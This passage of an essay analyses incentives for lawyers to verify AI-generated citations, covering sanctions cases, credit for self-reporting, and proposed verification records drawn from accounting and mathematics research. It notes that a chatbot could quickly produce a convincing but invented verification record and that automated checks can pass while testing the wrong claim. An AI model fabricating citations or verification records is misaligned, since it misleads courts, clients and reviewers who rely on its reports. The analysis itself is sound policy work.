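Courts want lawyers who discover a false citation to report it at once, as Castel made clear in *Mata*. But leniency toward lawyers who do so reduces L, which weakens the reason to check before filing. In the example with certain exposure and a $10,000 loss, suppose a lawyer who apologizes can expect to lose only $2,000. Skipping the check now costs $200 on average, so the lawyer goes back to signing without checking.

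Courts can avoid this by saving the largest reduction for lawyers who report the error before anyone else finds it. A lawyer has to look for errors to qualify, so someone who filed in a hurry at midnight has a reason to reread the brief in the morning. A lawyer who apologizes only after a challenge should get a smaller reduction, enough to discourage a cover-up. Rodriguez's amendment allows this but doesn't distinguish between the two situations.

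Leniency toward people who sign other people's work is riskier. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. His candor deserves some credit, but if a late delivery excuses the signer, lawyers have less reason to insist on seeing a brief in time to check it. A Wyoming judge took a middle course in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, fining the lawyer who drafted the papers $3,000 and two others whose names were on them $1,000 each.

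Judges also have to look at the correction. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that the quotations in a filing didn't exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. Giving credit for a correction like that would reward the signer for making the error harder to notice.

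### Records of what the reviewer checked

Two proposals from November 2026 would have reviewers keep a detailed record of what they checked. Neither is about court filings, but both also involve a professional who has to vouch for AI output.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes that accountants write down their own estimate before they see the AI's answer. The AI then has to link each claim to a source. The accountant records whether they agree, what other evidence they consulted and where their reasoning differs. Any claim that lacks support becomes an exception, which the accountant must resolve, accept with a reason or respond to by withholding a conclusion before they can finish the record and sign.

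In one invented example, the calculated expected loss on a $1 million loan portfolio is $12,000. The record includes that figure but no professional conclusion, because nobody has established that the economic assumptions behind it are adequate. From an ordinary signature below "$12,000", a reader couldn't tell whether the estimate was sound or only the arithmetic was correct.

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) make a similar proposal for research in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*. They were responding partly to OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, far more than human referees could read. Their main concern is that a computer check can succeed but test the wrong claim. Under their method, the list of claims is fixed before any checking starts. Several tools then test each claim, and the AI translates each test back into plain language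 so that a person can compare it with the original claim.

They tried part of the method on the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the software split the claim into two readings. It disproved that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proved that it rounds to 0.37. Only the author could say which reading was meant, and a report marked only "verified" would have hidden that choice.

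A record for legal briefs could list each citation, the point it supports, the supporting passage and the person who read it. An opponent could then check a doubtful citation in a minute or two, and a supervisor could see which cases nobody had opened. New York's new guide already tells lawyers to keep a record of their verification, though it leaves the details to them.

One objection is that people will fill in the record without doing the review. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory verification can "become ceremonial," and that writing down an estimate first may make people cling to a mistake. Their software can check that every field is filled in, but not that the entries are true or the judgment is sound. AI makes the problem worse because a chatbot could produce a convincing record for 20 citations in seconds, including invented explanations like those Verma found.

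In the incentive model, suppose that an honest record adds $100 to the $750 check, while a fake one costs $20. Honesty now costs $830 more than cheating, up from $750, so the record has made the problem slightly worse. But it may also make cheating easier to expose and punish, since a fabricated record is good evidence of bad faith. If exposure rises to 90% and the loss to $10,000, a fake record costs $900 on average, which is more than the $830 it saves, so honest review pays. A record that nobody reads would be purely defensive paperwork, because it would not raise the chance of exposure or the loss.

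Courts and firms should ask for entries that are easy to verify and hard to invent. If a reviewer copies a passage from the cited opinion, software can compare it with the original, which isn't possible with an entry like "reviewed and confirmed". Eigner and colleagues suggest testing computer checks by changing a detail in a claim and seeing whether the check still passes. A law firm could test its reviewers in a similar way by occasionally planting a false citation in a draft, then removing it before filing if nobody noticed.

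Neither group has shown that its records improve people's work. Eigner and colleagues haven't measured how many errors their method finds or how much time it takes. Huang and colleagues outline an experiment that would compare accountants who only see the AI's advice with accountants who also have to complete the verification step. They recommend measuring accuracy and time separately, which could show whether the verification step helped accountants catch more errors or just produced more paperwork.
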